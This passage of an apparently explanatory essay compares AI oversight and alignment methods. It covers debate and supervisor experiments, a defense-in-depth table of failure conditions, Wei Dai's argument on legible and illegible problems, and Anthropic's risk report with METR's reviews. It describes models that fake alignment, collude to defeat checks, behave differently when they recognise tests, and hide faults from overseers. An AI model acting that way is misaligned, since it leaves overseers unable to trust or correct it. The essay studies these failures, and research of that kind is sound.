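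In the earlier illustration, checks had to stop 19% of IDA's failures to make it safer than AVL. In three of the four games, checks succeeded less often than that. The comparison is rough, since the AI in these games is always trying to beat its overseer, and an IDA system might fail without deceiving anyone. Engels and colleagues also simulated only single steps, and calculated the results for chains by assuming that nothing carries over from one step to the next.

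Later experiments help show when an overseer can catch a stronger system's mistakes. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a weaker model judge a stronger model's answers to coding and logic problems, with or without a critic. In three of five pairings, adding the critic made the judge 7.3 to 10 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong answer and hardly changed how often it rejected a right one. In the other two, the critic made no difference. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked its claims instead of summarizing them. This rule is plausible but not established, because the study covered only five pairings.

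The best format may depend on how weak the judge is. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tries to replace debate with cooperation by having two AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judges' results by 6.3% on average but made stronger judges' results slightly worse. The overseer also does not always have to be the stronger system. According to *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), a model of the same size from a different family checked answers to multiple-choice exam questions as well as a much stronger model did, though the stronger model was better at checking answers to open-ended trivia questions.

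Supervisors can also step in while an AI is working. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), five AI supervisors watched other AI agents work and could intervene at checkpoints. The two best, Gemini 3.8 Flash and the small open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, also reasoned the most at each checkpoint. Four of the five rarely raised false alarms, and unnecessary interventions did little harm. This is encouraging for Worley's idea of stopping to check, although spotting ordinary mistakes is easier than catching an agent that hides its mistakes.

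IDA also depends on people, and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes the human overseer as "fast becoming the weak link". In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people on scientific and technological topics outside their expertise. Questioning a single AI adviser did not help them. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised their accuracy from 41.3%, but only to 57.6%. Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. In one test, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from about 85% to 79%.

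People also tend to look hard only when something seems wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with an AI agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed a test, and sometimes contained a defect that the tests did not reveal. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling confident that they had checked properly. Hidden defects matter more for IDA because they can pass into the next round without giving people a reason to stop.

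## Checking for shared failures and overconfident decision makers

Worley compares approaches as though people will pick one and the outcome will depend only on whether it works. In practice, developers combine several methods, and the people who decide when to release an AI respond to what researchers seem to have solved. An approach that looks safest on its own may therefore add little to the methods already in use, and it may contribute to a disaster even if it works.

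### Why the second-safest method can be the worse partner

Suppose that method A fails 10% of the time, B fails 12% and C fails 20%. A developer is using A and can add one of the others as a backup, so that a disaster happens only if both methods fail. Judged singly, B is the better backup. But suppose also that B fails every time A does, while C fails independently of A. The chance of a disaster is

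P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(backup fails, given that A fails)

With B as the backup, both methods fail 0.10 × 1.00, or 10%, of the time, which is no better than using A alone. With C, both fail 0.10 × 0.20, or 2%, of the time. B is therefore the worse backup, even though it is the second-safest method on its own. The developer needs to know how often each backup fails when A has failed, but a ranking of single methods compares only how often each fails overall.

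Worley's ranking may be an example of this. He puts AVL ahead of IDA because he thinks IDA has all of AVL's risks and some of its own. If that means IDA fails whenever AVL does, IDA is like method B, and adding it to AVL achieves nothing. NEA, which he ranks last, might be the more useful backup if someone could build it and combine it with AVL.

Engineers call the use of several protections "defense in depth". Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask how well it would work for AI alignment. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, and a single technique that fails 1% of the time would be ten times safer. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often favour a technique that fails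 in unusual circumstances over one that fails less often but in the same circumstances as the rest.

### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai compare seven techniques, including debate and IDA. Three of the others train a model by giving it feedback:

- In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's outputs, and developers train the model to produce the kind that people prefer.
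- In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another AI does some or all of the judging, following principles that people have written.
- In weak-to-strong generalization, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the model will outperform its supervisor.

Representation engineering involves looking for patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then altering them to change the model's behaviour. Scientist AI, a system proposed by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals in the world.

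For each technique, they asked whether any of seven conditions would give it a non-negligible chance of failing:

- **Cost:** developers are unwilling or unable to bear the technique's "safety tax", which is usually a loss of performance.
- **Capability:** AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** models start pretending to be aligned early in their development.
- **Collusion:** AI systems work together to defeat a technique that relies on some of them to check others.
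- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas.
- **Evaluation:** judging a piece of work is not much easier than producing it.
- **Generalization:** a model that behaves well in training behaves dangerously in new situations.

Dung and Mai judged each of the 49 pairs by argument, citing experiments where they could. RLHF, for example, passes the cost test because it also makes models more useful, so companies would pay for it anyway. It passes the collusion test because the feedback comes only from people. It fails the capability test because people cannot accurately judge work far beyond their own skills. In the table, a cross marks a technique they consider vulnerable, and a question mark means they are unsure.

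| | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Evaluation | Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | | × | × | | × | × | × |
| RLAIF | | × | × | × | × | × | × |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | | × | × | × | × | × | × |
| Debate | ? | × | | × | × | × | × |
| Representation engineering | | | × | | | | × |
| Scientist AI | × | ? | | ? | | | |
| IDA | × | | | | | | × |

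The three feedback techniques are cheap and easy to combine because they all fit the usual way of training large models. But they share five weaknesses, so a company that uses all three may have much less protection than it appears to. Dung and Mai call dangerous generalization one of the most pressing research problems because it threatens every technique except Scientist AI.

They regard Scientist AI and IDA as promising on paper, but doubt that competing companies would accept the cost. In IDA, a person has to break down every task, and some tasks may eventually become too complex for that. They suggest that publicly funded projects might be better placed to try these methods, and consider Scientist AI the more tractable.

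For the leading companies, they recommend research on combining debate with representation engineering. By their table, only generalization clearly threatens both. Representation engineering withstands the other four conditions that threaten debate, and debate withstands deception, which threatens representation engineering. However, they knew of no one who had built debate into a highly capable general model. Cost also differs from the other conditions because a second technique can only add to it, so representation engineering can't help if debate turns out to be too expensive.

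### How far to trust the table

IDA does well in Dung and Mai's table partly because of some doubtful judgements. They mark it as free of deception and collusion, but in the accompanying discussion they say that AIs working on different parts of a task may be prone to both. They also say that the difficulty of evaluation is not relevant to IDA. Yet Worley's case for preferring IDA to NEA depends on people checking the AI between rounds, which is of little use if they can't judge what they see. With these three weaknesses added, IDA would have five, as many as RLHF.

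The table also gives a reason to doubt Worley's grouping of approaches. He puts debate and IDA in one family, while Dung and Mai separate them because a person directly breaks down the task only in IDA. The rows for debate and IDA match in only two of the seven columns. If the table is even roughly right, one position in a ranking cannot describe both methods.

Even a correct table would not show how strongly two techniques' failures are correlated. Suppose a dangerous condition arises 20% of the time, and each of two techniques fails half the time when it does and never otherwise. Each technique then fails 10% of the time overall. If they fail independently of each other once the condition has arisen, both will fail 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.50, or 5%, of the time. Both would fail 1% of the time if their failures were completely independent, and 10% if they were perfectly correlated. A shared cross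 in the table suggests that two techniques may fail together, but people still have to estimate how often.

Dung and Mai describe their analysis as highly exploratory and uncertain, and say their lists of techniques and conditions are not exhaustive. The most useful part for Worley's method is the procedure of listing how each approach could fail, then checking whether the same failure appears on two lists. Once the lists are made, the check takes little extra work.

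### How a solution can cause false confidence

A well-chosen combination of methods could still do harm by succeeding, according to Wei Dai's argument about legible and illegible safety problems. It has four steps:

1. Company leaders and policymakers are unlikely to release a powerful AI, or allow its release, while they can see that it has an unsolved safety problem.
2. They may well release it despite an illegible problem, which is one they don't recognize because it is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot.
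3. Solving the legible problems therefore brings the release forward.
4. An earlier release leaves less time to solve the illegible problems.

Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems does little to prevent an existential catastrophe and may even do harm. In his view, making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait for a solution. He acknowledges that legibility is a matter of degree and that he treats it as all or nothing for simplicity.

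For example, suppose that leaders will release an AI once researchers solve the visible problems, which will take ten years. Suppose also that researchers will solve the obscure problems at some point in the next twenty years, with every moment equally likely. The chance that they solve the obscure problems before the release is then 50%. If extra work on the visible problems succeeds in solving them in eight years, that chance falls to 40%, which makes a disaster more likely.

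Worley's test would not catch this. He counts a false positive when people trust an approach, try it and see it fail, but here every method people tried has worked. One could call the whole plan for making the AI safe a false positive, since it ends in disaster. But a researcher who asks only whether a method for one visible problem will work could give that method a perfect score. By Dai's reasoning, a better method for that problem could even be more dangerous, because it would lead to an earlier release.

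Dai had the idea while trying to work out why it bothered him that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. He had long wanted more philosophers in the field, but realized he wanted them to work on problems that are currently illegible. When a commenter suggested that Carlsmith could make such problems legible to Anthropic's employees, Dai agreed and said he hoped Carlsmith would do more of this.

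### Whether leaders would wait

Many commenters rejected the first step. One called it "the halt assumption" and pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler. Another expected that competition would make leaders release an AI even if someone had clearly shown a 20% chance of a catastrophic safety problem. A third thought that releasing powerful AI despite unsolved problems might be the best option, given the risks of inaction. This argument resembles the objection that others will build AI anyway.

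Dai replied that one can restate the argument to cover only problems that are likely to delay a release. For most companies, he suggested, these include an AI that expresses a wish to cause human extinction or helps terrorists on demand. The restated argument is easier to defend but applies to much less research. For example, another commenter considered it extremely unlikely that Anthropic would slow down because of flaws in its "model spec", the document that sets out how its models should behave. If so, improving that document would not bring releases forward, and might make the models safer.

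Suppose that, in the earlier example, some leaders will release the AI in year nine whatever happens, and that a disaster follows if either kind of problem remains unsolved. Without the extra work, these leaders would certainly cause a disaster, because the visible problems would remain. With it, the visible problems are gone by year eight, and there is a 45% chance that the obscure ones are too. The work therefore raises the chance of a good outcome by 45 percentage points if leaders will not wait, and lowers it by 10 if they will. It does more harm than good only if the chance that they will wait is above 45/55, or about 82%.

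The result depends heavily on when impatient leaders would act. If they would release the AI in year five, before researchers could solve the visible problems even with extra help, the extra work could not prevent a disaster. It would then do more harm than good if there were any chance that leaders would wait.

Some recent evidence suggests that visible problems can slow companies down. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents in which AI systems misbehaved. This supports only a weak version of the first step. Slowing some training is much less than holding back an AI until researchers have solved the problem, and the companies were responding to incidents that had already happened, which are about as visible as a safety problem can be.

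### Prerequisites and side effects

Dai himself raised another objection, which he attributed to Christiano. As Dai reconstructed it, solving an illegible problem may first require solving a more legible one. For example, researchers might need experience aligning today's models, through methods such as RLHF, before they can align much more capable ones. Dai was not convinced that the second problem depends on the first, or that existing approaches to it are promising. He would also ask Christiano whether there are even less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

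Dai advises researchers to consider moving on once a problem becomes legible, if other illegible ones remain. A commenter suggested that the best time to work on a danger may be just before AI becomes capable enough to cause it, when researchers can test their ideas on real systems. By then the problem will probably be legible, because experiments can demonstrate it, so someone who followed Dai's advice too strictly might abandon the problem just as it became possible to solve.

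John Wentworth worried more about side effects than about false confidence. He thought people who make progress on legible problems often make the illegible ones worse, and gave RLHF as his main example. This mechanism differs from Dai's because if training a model on people's approval teaches it to hide faults, the model becomes more dangerous even if its release date stays the same. If Wentworth is right, people should ask both whether each method works and how it affects the problems it was not meant to solve.

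Wentworth also distrusted the form of the argument, which is that a straightforward improvement is a bad idea because other people will respond to it badly. Dai compared it to the familiar argument against making AI more capable. Wentworth saw a difference, since capability research directly builds something dangerous. Dai answered that a more capable AI also does harm only if people respond badly, by releasing it too early or failing to secure it. The comparison shows that the argument's form is not enough reason to reject it, but it doesn't establish how leaders will respond.

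Another commenter thought that many safety researchers already accept the basic logic and disagree with Dai mainly about which problems leaders will fail to notice. Some expect the dangers to become obvious as AI improves, in which case researchers should prepare solutions for when leaders want them. Dai is more pessimistic, especially about philosophical problems. A commenter replied that most of those problems could wait until after AGI exists, as long as the AGI is corrigible, but conceded that someone would have to decide when to correct it and that public pressure could replace right answers with wrong ones.

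Dai applied the same reasoning to people who campaign against building advanced AI. He thought MIRI focused too much on one danger, takeover by a misaligned AI. If someone made a breakthrough in alignment, the public would see no further reason for caution, although other serious problems would remain. In his view, perhaps the most important illegible problem is that decision makers don't realize they should look beyond the problems they can see.

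### Why Anthropic's models seemed low-risk

Decision makers already have to act on judgements of this kind. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the risk that its models are misaligned and cause catastrophic harm. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in February.

The rating rests on several claims, including that the models probably have no strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment. This resembles defense in depth, since one claim may hold if another is false. But Anthropic also lists the possibility that its models recognize tests more often than it believes. A model that behaves differently when it recognizes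 a test could appear both less capable and better aligned than it is, so the first two claims could fail together, like methods A and B.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tended to agree that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

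Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A weakness can therefore be legible to a company's leaders but not to policymakers who see only what it publishes.

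A policymaker who learned only that Anthropic rated the risk as low and that outside reviewers tended to agree could easily become too confident. Limited capabilities are a reason to trust the current models but not more capable successors. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached a similarly mixed verdict on the danger from AI that speeds up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.
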